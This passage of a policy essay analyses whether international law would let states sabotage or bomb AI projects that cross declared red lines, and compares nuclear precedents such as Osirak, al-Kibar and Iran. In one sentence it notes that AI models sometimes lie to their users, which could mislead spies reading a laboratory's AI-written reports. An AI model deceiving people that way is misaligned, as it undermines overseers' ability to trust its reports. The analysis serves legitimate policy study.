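Publishing a doctrine may itself be unlawful. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that if a use of force would be unlawful, a state's declared readiness to use it is a threat that Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids. Its example was threatening force to make another state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths", and a policy on AI research is surely one of those. If self-defence does not cover bombing a research project, State A breaks the Charter by declaring that it will bomb any datacenter where AI systems design their successors, even if no state ever crosses that line.

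Nuclear deterrence survived this rule because the nuclear powers describe their threats as a reply to aggression. Judge Stephen Schwebel, in a dissent reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, stressed that this was the long-standing practice of the Security Council's five permanent members. A doctrine of sabotaging AI research has no such practice behind it, and its threats respond to what a state does inside its own laboratories rather than to aggression.

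State A could try to make its declaration lawful by adding that it will act only as the Charter permits. It would then threaten nothing unlawful, but on any of the usual readings of imminence it would threaten hardly any AI projects. Or it could limit the declaration to cyber operations below the level of force. That would not be a threat of force, but it might supply the coercive purpose that makes sabotage an unlawful intervention. A published escalation ladder that ends in bombing would frighten developers most, but it has the least legal support.

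The rule would not cover a secret plan to bomb the same datacenter, because the judges were concerned with intentions that a state signals. A cautious legal adviser therefore has a reason to recommend silence, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that law will bring sabotage into the open. If the state then struck and claimed self-defence, Article 51 would require it to report its measures to the Security Council immediately. Article XII lets the attacker delay its public statement until security permits, but this does not excuse a signatory from the Charter's stricter duty to report.

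A government that published an unlawful doctrine would probably face few consequences in court. Lubin quotes the legal scholar Matthew Waxman's judgement that the law on threats is poorly developed beyond a ban on the most blatantly aggressive ones. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The International Criminal Court can in principle prosecute leaders for planning a war of aggression, but the threshold is very high and neither country has joined the court. The main damage would be to relations with allies, whose own lawyers would have to advise on whether to lend airfields or share intelligence.

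### Countermeasures and necessity

A government that gives up on self-defence has other legal arguments, mostly set out in the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. One is countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. They cannot involve force, and the 1996 opinion mentions in passing that armed reprisals in peacetime are considered unlawful, so bombing is ruled out. Cyber sabotage that would otherwise be unlawful intervention might qualify, but only in response to a breach by the other state, and Corn and Jensen find that AI research seldom involves one.

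The risk of losing control of an AI system might support such a doctrine. The International Court of Justice recognised in 1996 that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. If governments extended that duty to AI, a state that let a laboratory run a system it could not control would be in breach, and its neighbours could take countermeasures. The argument would not apply to a rival that kept its systems under full control in order to dominate other states. Countermeasures should also be reversible as far as possible, and a state must normally demand that the breach stop before taking them. Corrupting a training run that the developer can restore from a saved copy might meet these conditions, but destroying the chips would not.

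A state can plead necessity even if no one has done anything wrong. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast. No state protested, and the International Law Commission later treated the episode as an example of necessity. A runaway AI system resembles a leaking tanker more than an invading army, since nobody intends the harm. Necessity also allows earlier action than Webster's test for self-defence. In 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain to happen. Hungary lost because its fears were too uncertain, and anyone predicting the behaviour of a future AI system would face the same difficulty.

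The other conditions are even harder to meet. The act must be the only way to avert the danger, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state it affects. A state that helped to create the danger cannot plead necessity, which would be a problem for a government that had spent years racing to build the same technology. The plea also cannot excuse a breach of the most basic rules of international law, of which the ban on aggression is the standard example. A few lawyers think that very limited uses of force might be exempt from this last restriction. Even on their view, attacking a working datacenter in the territory of a nuclear power is very different from destroying an abandoned wreck on a reef.

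### What the Security Council could authorise

The Security Council can authorise force once it determines that there is a threat to the peace, even if no attack is imminent, so it is the one body that could plainly legalise a preventive strike on an AI project. It can also set rules for all states, as it did in 2004 when it required them, whatever treaties they had signed, to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. A similar resolution could limit training runs and chip clusters.

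The leading AI projects are in the United States and China, which are both permanent members of the Security Council and could veto any action against themselves. A permanent member must abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but not from votes on enforcement. A project in a country without a veto or a powerful friend would be more exposed. If the United States and China agreed that such a project was dangerous, they would need seven other votes and no veto from Russia, Britain or France to authorize action against it.

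The version of the draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, lists an appeal to the Security Council among the milder steps that should come before a strike. This understates the appeal's importance, because a Council vote could make an otherwise unlawful strike lawful, while sanctions and visa bans only put pressure on the offender.

### What a treaty could change

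Article XII allows action against any state that breaks the treaty's limits, "whether a Party or a non‑Party". Under the general law of treaties, an agreement does not bind a state that has not accepted it. A country outside the treaty that trained a forbidden model would not have breached it and would keep the Charter's full protection against bombing.

The strategy still depends on reaching such countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring other AI developers into the agreement or "sufficiently suppress" their work. In an essay for MIRI, Abecassis recalls an earlier proposal that signatories should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" in a country outside the agreement. The treaty would make such a strike safer for the attacker, because the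 other signatories would have promised not to punish it. The country attacked would keep all its legal rights but lose potential helpers.

The signatories also could not agree among themselves to override the Charter, because Article 103 gives a state's Charter obligations priority over its obligations under any other treaty. They might change how governments read Article 51, since state practice influences how treaties are interpreted, and a reading that nearly every state had signed would be hard to ignore. But a wider right of self-defence would not be limited to superintelligence. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, which criticises recent American uses of force, warns that "every precedent accepted becomes a precedent available." A government could invoke the wider right against a rival's biological laboratories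 or missile factories.

The legal case is much stronger between signatories, because consent lifts the ban on force. The African Union's founding treaty already lets it intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. A treaty on AI could do something similar, with each party agreeing in advance that the others may disable undeclared chip clusters on its territory. It would also make forbidden research a breach of law, which would allow countermeasures. Article XII starts from self-defence instead. A clause based on consent would give the parties no claim against outsiders, but they would not have to argue that research can amount to an armed attack, and other states could not rely on the same justification without a treaty of their own.

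Advance consent has a poor record when the text is vague. In 1960 Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the constitution of newly independent Cyprus, and each reserved the right to "take action" to restore it. Turkey cited that right when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the military government in Athens. Lawyers still dispute whether "action" included force, and Turkish troops remain on the island. Article XII is better drafted because it explicitly names military action and prohibits permanent occupation.

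A state's consent also lasts only as long as its membership. Article XII would still permit action against a signatory that had withdrawn, but that state would then be a non-member with its rights under the UN Charter intact. A government that had decided to build superintelligence would therefore have good reason to give notice of withdrawal, and once it had left, attackers could no longer rely on its consent, their best legal argument.

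## Whether the forbidden line could be defined and its crossing detected

A government that attacked an AI project would have to show that the project had done what its doctrine forbids, whichever legal argument it used. That requires a line that rivals understand and that spies or inspectors can check. In his MIRI essay, Abecassis sets three conditions for a useful line: it must be impossible to reach the dangerous result without crossing it, other states must be able to monitor it, and the state making the threat must be able to communicate it clearly. The main candidates are AGI, an intelligence recursion and a limit on the computing power used in training, and each fails at least one condition.

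### A line at AGI

A government could announce that it will not let a rival build AGI, but the usual definition of AGI leaves open how many tasks the system must handle and how well it must do them compared with people. Two honest analysts could test the same system and disagree about whether it is AGI, since it might outdo specialists at programming and fail at something a new employee learns in a week. The CNAS report warns that the emergence of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable".

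Outsiders mostly see released products and published test scores, so a laboratory could hide an advance by keeping its best system for internal use. Any warning would also come late, because nobody can test a system until it exists.

A line drawn at superintelligence would be even harder to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no inspector could safely test for that ability. The drafters would have preferred to limit what trained systems can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. They therefore set limits at earlier stages, on training runs, chips and research.

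### The dispute over an intelligence recursion

Hendrycks expects a recursion involving thousands of AI systems working at once to take months, and expects rivals to be able to notice and disrupt it. But a datacenter full of AI systems doing research probably looks much like one that answers customers' questions, with the same chips and a similar demand for power and cooling. A rival would need an informant or access to the laboratory's computers to learn that no human was directing the experiments.

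Wildeford and Delaney contrast this with nuclear deterrence, where the other side can see a missile launch and cannot mistake it for something else. They also consider the nuclear line for most countries, which is building a bomb at all, reasonably clear. They doubt that AI development offers anything comparable. A project might move underground or spread its training over many sites, and a rival that could see the project might still misjudge how dangerous its systems were. MAIM's defender replied under their article that the largest projects still depend on vast, centralised computing power. That is a good answer to the worry about hidden projects, but it doesn't address the risk that a rival would misjudge the work inside them.

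The two sides also disagree about how fast a recursion could happen. In their AI Frontiers reply, Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to Abecassis the view that it could take only days to weeks, and answer that most projections say months to years. Abecassis's essay gives no such figure, but it reports that others think a recursion could plausibly outrun any response. The draft treaty, which Abecassis co-wrote, predicts that AI-run research will produce substantially superhuman AI in "months or a few years", which is close to the range Hendrycks and Khoja cite.

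Abecassis's better argument is that a government that waits for the recursion is reacting as late as it possibly could, however fast the recursion runs. Suppose analysts need two months to notice a recursion and another to confirm it. A six-month recursion would then leave three months for warnings, sanctions and sabotage, and a three-month recursion would leave none.

Delaney, in the IAPS paper, thinks the line might work if AI progresses at a moderate pace. A rival may be caught by surprise if progress is too fast, and has less reason to strike if progress is so slow that the leader may never gain a decisive advantage. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to respond. But spies are better at reporting what a laboratory is doing now than at predicting what an unprecedented technology will do next. Many influential people in China also doubt that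 today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so Chinese leaders might see the evidence and dismiss it.

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a recursion may be too close to superintelligence to be a workable line. If so, they say, inspections could support earlier lines with wider safety margins. Abecassis proposes a similar solution but would give up the recursion line from the start.

### Autonomy that arrives by degrees

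Even a slow recursion may have no recognisable beginning at which to draw the line. Abecassis expects the help that the best models give AI researchers to increase smoothly. A developer can also come closer to autonomous research without aiming at it, because a model trained to be the best at programming will probably be better at AI research too.

Abecassis adds that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be, even at a single task such as finding software vulnerabilities. They can also extend a model's abilities after its main training run, through further training or software that lets it act as an agent, with results they can't entirely foresee. A laboratory might therefore cross the line without realising it, and a foreign government would have to notice the change from a distance.

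Delaney calls the recursion line "quite fuzzy and continuous" because a laboratory might hand research over to AI gradually, starting with coding, then the choice of experiments, then the choice of problems, while people stay in charge of a shrinking remainder. Suppose that its AI systems choose experiments better than its staff do, but have never invented a training method as good as the best human ones. Foreign analysts could disagree about whether the systems already do autonomous research, and each side would be right about some of the work.

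The gradual approach also helps a developer that wants to cross the line without provoking anyone. Strategists call this salami slicing, taking an advantage in pieces too small to justify a response. If AI systems speed up a laboratory's research by 10% every month, it will be working about three times as fast after a year and almost ten times as fast after two, but no single month would look like the moment to strike.

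A more exact definition can be evaded too. The tighter trigger suggested earlier for State A's invented declaration was a training run with "no person approving the experiments". One employee who spent ten seconds on each proposal could approve nearly 3,000 in an eight-hour day, which would satisfy the wording.

Stolen documents could also mislead a spy. The treaty's drafters note that AI models sometimes lie to their users, so an intelligence service that stole reports written by a foreign laboratory's AI systems might greatly overestimate the systems' research ability.

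### A limit on training compute

A numerical limit avoids arguments about what counts as autonomous. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval for those above 10^22, and limits further training of existing models to 10^23. Article XII permits attacks only on activities "aimed at" superintelligence, but under Article II the parties must assume that any project exceeding the training limits without authorisation has that aim, whatever its owners say.

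The developer knows how many operations a training run uses, but outsiders can't observe the number. A datacenter with 100,000 H100 chips, large enough to be hard to hide, could perform 10^24 operations in less than three hours if it ran perfectly. One with 10,000 chips would need a little more than a day. Satellite images can show that the building exists, but not whether it is being used for illegal training or lawful work. By the time an informant reported the run, it would probably be over.

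The draft deals with this by controlling chips as well. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A cluster at that limit would have to run perfectly for two years to reach 10^24 operations, so a cheat would have to link many small clusters. To try to prevent this, the draft also counts separate machines as one cluster if they have fast connections or work together.

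Better methods would weaken the limit even if everybody obeyed it. The drafters cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use 10^22 operations to match a run that takes 10^24 today, and the largest unmonitored cluster could perform that many in about a week. A single breakthrough could shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, equalled about two years of ordinary progress. The treaty therefore restricts research as well as training, but research is much harder to see from abroad than a building.

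The limit would also miss a recursion run by models that already exist, because thousands of copies of a trained model could design experiments without any of them exceeding a training limit. The drafters acknowledge that once such a system exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, and that this would be more invasive. Their text focuses on training because they want to stop development before then.

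Abecassis would move the line further back, to making advanced chips or concentrating them in large datacenters. Governments could monitor either much more easily.

| Line | What an outsider can see | Warning before the danger | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Released products and published test scores | Little or none | Keep the best system in-house |
| Intelligence recursion | The datacenter, but not who directs the research | Months, if the recursion is slow | Hand over research gradually, with token human approval |
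| 10^24 training operations | The datacenter, but not the size of the run | Uncertain, because nobody knows what scale is dangerous | Use better methods, link small clusters or rely on existing models |
| Large unmonitored chip clusters | Chip sales, power use and construction | Probably years | Smuggle chips or spread them out |

Force is hardest to justify when it enforces the limits that are easiest to monitor. A university could own a cluster above the 16-chip limit and use it only to train weather models. The legal argument for self-defence is weak even against a recursion, and it would be much weaker against a cluster of chips. Crossing such a limit is therefore a better trigger for inspections and export controls than for bombing.

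### Which nuclear lines held

Governments have drawn lines around nuclear programmes for decades. The political scientists Dan Altman and Nicholas Miller studied these lines in *Red Lines in Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2017). Their findings favour precise lines that outsiders can verify, because a vague or unobservable line lets a state advance its programme without clearly crossing it.

In 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, said that Iran must not complete the medium-enriched uranium needed for a first bomb. Analysts took this to mean about 240 kilograms. International inspectors regularly reported the size of the stockpile, and Iran kept it below that amount by converting some of the uranium into reactor fuel. But Iran also installed thousands more centrifuges, which shortened the time it would need to make a bomb. In Abecassis's terms, Netanyahu's line met the conditions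 on monitoring and communication but did not meet the remaining one, because Iran could get closer to a bomb without crossing it. A compute limit could fail in the same way if developers kept improving their methods while staying under it.

A government that relies on a rival for help with something else may prefer to overlook the crossing of even a precise line. In 1984, Ronald Reagan wrote to Pakistan's president that enriching uranium above 5% would cross a line. Pakistan went well beyond 5%, but American aid continued until 1990, largely because Washington needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

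### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose that 5% of suspect AI projects have crossed the line, and that intelligence services catch 90% of those but also wrongly flag 10% of the rest. These figures are invented, and they are fairly optimistic about how well intelligence services can judge what happens inside a foreign laboratory.

Of 1,000 suspect projects, 50 have crossed and the services flag 45 of them. The other 950 have not crossed, and the services flag 95 of those. The chance that a flagged project has crossed is therefore

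45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 0.32.

The services correctly classify 90% of innocent projects and 90% of guilty ones, but about two in three of their alarms are false. Innocent projects are so much more common that the 10% wrongly flagged outnumber the 90% of guilty projects correctly flagged.

A government that wanted to be 60% sure before it struck, as in the earlier arithmetic, would not strike a flagged project. If announcing a doctrine and preparing its plans had lowered that threshold to 20%, it would strike all 140 flagged projects, including 95 that had not crossed the line. Such mistakes would also give developers less reason to stay behind the line. For 60% of flags to be correct, the services would have to cut their false-alarm rate from 10% to about 3%.

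If a second service with the same error rates independently flags the same project, the chance that the project has crossed the line rises to 81%. But if both services rely on the same defector, the second report adds nothing. Treating such reports as independent contributed to the faulty intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

The 5% also depends on where the drafter draws the line. If the line is so broad that half of all suspect projects have crossed it, 90% of the projects the same services flag are violators. A loose definition of autonomous research could therefore make intelligence look very reliable by counting ordinary laboratories as violators.

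### What inspectors could add

Direct access can correct errors that remote monitoring can't. The AI treaty's drafters cite the 1974 American–Soviet agreement to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons as a precedent for numerical limits. For years afterwards, American officials accused Moscow of probable violations based on seismic readings. The rock at the main Soviet test site carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, which made Soviet explosions look larger than they were. In 1988 each side let the other measure a test at its own site, and the two governments later agreed on checks that allowed the 1974 treaty to enter into force.

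Suppose inspectors visit the 140 flagged AI projects, 45 of which have crossed the line. They recognise 90% of real crossings and wrongly accuse 1% of innocent projects. They would accuse about 41 projects, about 98% of them correctly. They would clear 94 of the 95 innocent projects, but also four or five that had crossed.

Some projects would refuse a visit. If every project that had crossed the line refused, and so did a fifth of the innocent ones to protect trade secrets or military work, a project that refused would have a 70% chance of having crossed it. A government with the 60% threshold would therefore strike all 64 projects that refused, 19 of them innocent. The problem would be worse if inspectors couldn't keep secrets, because more innocent projects would refuse.

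The draft treaty would avoid much of this guesswork by putting inspectors in the datacenters before anyone became suspicious. A state would have to submit the code, data and planned size of any run above 10^22 operations. The run could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved it in writing. A technical body could then ask for saved copies of the model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices, but the drafters still list leaks of sensitive information among the treaty's drawbacks.

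Another proposal is to verify the research limits through whistleblowers and interviews. Its proponents estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. That small number would make monitoring easier as long as people do the research. A project that had given most of the work to AI systems would have fewer employees to interview, and those who remained might not understand what the systems were doing. Inspectors would then need the systems' own records, which a developer could withhold or falsify.

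### The channel between Washington and Beijing

No government has agreed to inspections like these. The United States and China have begun setting up talks about AI, a slower approach that may eventually help. According to CNAS, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit in Washington, which produced the regular dialogue and the incident channel, brought no major breakthrough, but that analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

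Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Shared methods could matter more than the incident channel for drawing a line. If both governments measured autonomous research in the same way, they would at least be working from the same numbers when they disagreed. But they would have to keep updating the test as AI systems improved.

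The incident channel was still mostly undefined two days before the Shenzhen meeting. Public statements did not cover who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent described it as a way for each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Such warnings would help if a laboratory lost control of a system and its government wanted to prevent a panicked attack. A state that had deliberately started a recursion would have no incident to report, and a suspicious rival would need a channel for asking questions and a reason to believe the answers.

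In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders did agree that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no way of checking compliance.

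The agreement covers how armies use AI, whereas MAIM's trigger concerns how laboratories develop it. The two governments could extend the agreement to require that people also direct AI research. Without inspections, though, either side could have an employee approve whatever its AI systems proposed and claim to be complying.

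## What followed when states announced they would attack weapons programmes

No government has yet enforced a red line on an AI project, so the closest evidence comes from states that bombed, or threatened to bomb, foreign weapons programmes. Four questions help compare these cases: what the state announced and when, whether the target stopped its programme, whether the announcing state attacked, and whether other states then made the same claim.

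### The rule Israel announced after Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The reactor was not yet running. Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was inspecting its nuclear sites.

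Israel had published no conditions for such an attack. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that Israel had privately asked Iran in 1977 to join it in bombing Iraq's nuclear sites. Two days after the raid, Prime Minister Menachem Begin told reporters that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction to use against it. He soon added that the raid would be a precedent for every future Israeli government. This policy became known as the Begin doctrine.

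A rule announced after the raid could not have deterred Iraq from building Osirak, but it might have discouraged Iraq from trying again. Instead, Iraq increased its efforts. Braut-Hegghammer concludes from Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Until then, Iraq's political push for a weapon had been "inconsistent at best", according to the same research, quoted in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*.

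The raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but Iraq was still close to being able to build a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the work in 1991. Braut-Hegghammer adds in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, that Iraq had wanted Osirak for the know-how, and that an attack can drive a programme underground while outsiders wrongly assume the danger has passed.

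No one can say how much of Iraq's reaction was due to the bombs and how much to Begin's promise of more. But the promise gave Iraq no reason to keep its nuclear work in the open, because Begin's rule depended on who the enemy was and what Israel thought it intended, and accepting inspections had not protected Osirak. In the earlier arithmetic, a developer holds back only if a rival is much less likely to strike it for staying behind the line than for crossing it. Iraq had little reason to believe that staying behind the line would make an Israeli strike much less likely.

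Twelve days after the raid, the UN Security Council condemned it in *Resolution 487 (1981)* as a "clear violation" of the Charter and called on Israel to refrain from "any such acts or threats thereof". All fifteen members, including the United States, voted for the resolution. The phrase "or threats thereof" appears to cover Begin's promise.

Israel faced few practical consequences. The United States temporarily delayed the delivery of four fighter jets, then used its influence to block heavier penalties, such as suspending Israel from the IAEA. Iraq was at war with Iran and could not easily retaliate. Its one attempt, a missile attack on Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 Gulf War, failed, according to Iran Watch's *The Challenges of U.S. Preventive Military Action*.

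The doctrine also did not commit Israel to bombing every programme it disliked. Israel did not attack Algeria, which may have wanted nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann attributes this partly to the two countries not having fought a major war. A leader who publicly threatens to attack can face pressure to follow through, but Begin's successors seem to have applied or ignored his doctrine as they saw fit.

India came closest to imitating the raid. Indira Gandhi looked into destroying Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta with Israeli help in 1982 and 1984, and approved a plan, but India called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann reports that one reason was the fear that "the international community would condemn us". Although Resolution 487 had not stopped Israel, it may have helped to stop India from following Israel's example.

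### What Israel kept quiet in Syria

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria, that housed a nearly finished nuclear reactor. This time Israel did not announce the attack. It tried to stop Israeli journalists from reporting it, admitted in October only that it had struck something in Syria, and did not officially confirm the target until 2018.

Syria also preferred to say little. It complained to the UN that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, but claimed they had caused no casualties or damage. It then flattened the site and put up a new building there. At first only Iran, Russia and North Korea publicly condemned the attack. The Security Council did not debate it.

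Syria is not known to have tried to build another reactor. The opinion article *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (Chellaney, 2025) says that the strike delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without ending them, but the civil war that began in 2011 makes this hard to test. On the four questions, silence had better results than the Begin doctrine. The attack apparently ended the programme, Syria did not retaliate, and other governments had no new legal claim to copy.

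Israel might have escaped censure in 2007 even if it had announced the strike, though, because Syria's position differed from Iraq's after Osirak. Iraq's reactor had been open to inspectors, while Syria had hidden its own from them and would have exposed itself by complaining. Other governments also had less sympathy for Syria.

Silence also made it harder to verify what Israel had bombed in Syria. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, criticised the United States for withholding what it knew and Israel for bombing before inspectors could check. American officials made the evidence public in April 2008. By then Syria had cleared the site, and inspectors had to look for traces of uranium in the soil.

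George W. Bush's refusal to bomb the reactor is the best evidence in any of these cases that an announced doctrine could license attacks. Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, had asked him to do it. Bush recalled in his memoir that the Air Force could easily have carried out the strike, but that bombing a country "with no warning or announced justification would create severe blowback" (quoted in Fuhrmann's survey). He declined partly because he had no public reason to give, and critics of a declared doctrine fear that it would remove this obstacle.

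Five years earlier, however, Bush's administration had published a general doctrine of acting against emerging threats, and he evidently did not think it justified this attack. He also said that his intelligence agencies could not confirm that Syria had a weapons programme to go with the reactor. A broad doctrine may therefore do less to license a strike than a specific one that names the target and the forbidden act.

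### The American strategy of 2002

In June 2002 Bush told cadets at the West Point military academy that the United States had to confront threats before they emerged. The *National Security Strategy*, published that September, promised to act against such threats "before they are fully formed". It was aimed at terrorists and at hostile states seeking weapons of mass destruction, and it argued that the idea of an imminent threat had to be adapted to weapons that an enemy could hide and use without warning.

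Officials disagreed about when the strategy allowed force. Stromseth (2003), in *Law and Force After Iraq*, reads it as allowing force even when no attack was under way or imminent. William Taft, the State Department's legal adviser, read it more narrowly, as allowing force only with overwhelming evidence of an imminent threat and after peaceful remedies had been exhausted. A foreign government trying to learn what it had to avoid would have got different answers from the White House and the State Department's lawyers.

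Six months after publishing the strategy, the United States invaded Iraq. Its formal legal case rested on three Security Council resolutions rather than on the strategy, although the invasion looks like a clear case of a state announcing a doctrine and then acting on it. Taft and Buchwald (2003) explain the legal case in *Preemption, Iraq, and International Law*. Resolution 678 authorised force in 1990 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the area. Resolution 687 set the terms of the 1991 ceasefire, including disarmament. In Resolution 1441, of November 2002, the Council found Iraq in material breach of its obligations and gave it a final chance to comply. The United States argued that Iraq's breach of the ceasefire terms revived the permission to use force.

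Bush spoke of pre-emption to the American public on the eve of war, but his government did not present it to the Council as a legal ground, a difference Stromseth thinks significant. The American letter did describe the invasion as a step to defend the United States and the international community from Iraq. An announced legal justification is of limited help if a state's allies won't use it, and Britain and Australia, whose troops also took part, relied on the resolutions alone. Britain's attorney general had advised privately that international law did not recognise a broad doctrine of pre-emption.

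The resolutions proved more useful to the United States than its new doctrine, which is a reason to doubt that official limits will hold. In an addendum to Kirgis's *Armed Force in Iraq* (2003), the law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell objects that only the Council can revive one of its own resolutions, that the United States had treated the ceasefire as being in force until the day before it attacked, and that the 1990 permission never covered a change of government in Iraq. But the permission had no end date. American and British forces had already cited it for strikes in the 1990s, and in 1993 the UN secretary-general agreed with them. A declared doctrine on AI with no clear end date could be reused in the same way, long after the project that prompted it had closed.

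The states that had most reason to feel threatened reacted in different ways.

Iraq had already stopped its weapons programmes when the United States invaded, but American leaders did not believe it. American investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no stocks of banned weapons and no active nuclear programme. Saddam Hussein later told an American interrogator that he had left it unclear whether Iraq had such weapons partly because he feared Iran.

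Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, after secret talks that had begun around the time of the invasion of Iraq. The threat may have helped, but Libya had been seeking better relations with Washington for years, and the Belfer Center brief counts it among several states that had offered to trade their nuclear work for a settlement. Eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's government said at the time that Libya had been tricked into disarming.

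Iran stopped its organised work on weapon design in late 2003, according to American intelligence, but continued to develop uranium enrichment. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In a memorandum of March 2005, its foreign ministry attributed its weapons to the Bush administration's policy of pre-emptive attack. The policy was probably an excuse as well as a reason, since the weapons programme was much older.

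### Who took up the claim

Other governments soon claimed a right of pre-emption for themselves. Less than two weeks after the American strategy appeared, Jaswant Singh, a senior Indian minister, said that every country had such a right. In December 2002 the Australian prime minister, John Howard, said he would be willing to strike terrorists in another country who were about to attack Australia, and several of Australia's neighbours protested. Taiwan's defence minister refused in 2003 to rule out pre-emptive attacks on the Chinese mainland. Even France, which led the opposition to the Iraq war, included the possibility of pre-emptive action in its military programme for 2003 to 2008.

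Officials of states that the American strategy was aimed at also made the claim. Iran's defence minister, Ali Shamkhani, said in August 2004 that preventive operations were not an American monopoly, and a North Korean official said much the same about pre-emptive attack a few weeks later. That September, after terrorists seized a school in Beslan, Vladimir Putin said that Russia was seriously preparing preventive strikes against terrorists.

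Stromseth quotes the Yale lawyer Michael Reisman's warning that if every state is allowed to strike pre-emptively, hostile states will each have a reason to attack sooner, to be first.

There is much better evidence that the claim spread than that it changed the number of attacks. Most of these governments were talking about attacking terrorists, which is easier to defend than bombing another state's laboratories, and some were probably only replying to an American speech. Spain's prime minister and the foreign ministers of the Islamic Conference rejected the idea. None of the states named here went on to bomb a foreign nuclear weapons programme, though France joined the United States and Britain in bombing Syrian chemical weapons sites in 2018. Putin eventually used the claim to excuse a war, describing the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a pre-emptive response to aggression, but he would surely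 have found another justification.

For AI, how quickly other states adopted the claim may matter more than the number of attacks. India adopted it in less than two weeks, and officials in Iran and North Korea did so within two years. A state that announced a right to disable AI projects could expect its rivals to claim the same right almost immediately.

### Iran before and after the strikes

Iran is the case with the longest public record of threats. Begin's doctrine applied to it from the start, American presidents said repeatedly that it would not get a nuclear weapon, and in 2012 Netanyahu set a limit on its stock of medium-enriched uranium. Iran stayed within that limit while building up its centrifuges. Israel did not bomb the programme for the next thirteen years, although covert sabotage continued.

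Iran moved furthest from a weapon under the 2015 nuclear deal, in which it accepted a 3.67% cap on enrichment, a small uranium stockpile and close inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. In April 2021 an explosion that Iran blamed on Israel cut the power at its Natanz enrichment plant. Within days Iran said it would enrich to 60%, close to weapons grade. The lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder prescribe this kind of sabotage, short of open war, and here it was followed by a more dangerous programme.

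In the spring of 2025 America changed its demands on Iran's enrichment programme. In April Steve Witkoff, Donald Trump's envoy, suggested that Iran might keep enriching uranium to 3.67%. The next day he said it had to eliminate enrichment, and in May he called that a red line. American intelligence chiefs had testified in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Iran had therefore crossed the newest American red line, on enrichment, but not the oldest, on building a bomb.

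Israel attacked on 13 June, a day after the IAEA's board had declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, and American forces struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel called its attack pre-emptive and told the Security Council that it was acting against an existential threat. The United States reported its strikes to the Council as collective self-defence, and said they were meant to destroy Iran's enrichment capacity and remove the threat that Iran would obtain and use a nuclear weapon. Neither state claimed that an Iranian nuclear attack was on its way, so their arguments stretched imminence well beyond its traditional limits. *Weapons of Legal Justification* (Naderi, 2026), an article in an Iranian law journal, describes Israel's legal case as a pretext. Some other lawyers thought that Israel and Iran were already at war because they had exchanged missile attacks in 2024,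 in which case Israel did not need a new legal justification to attack.

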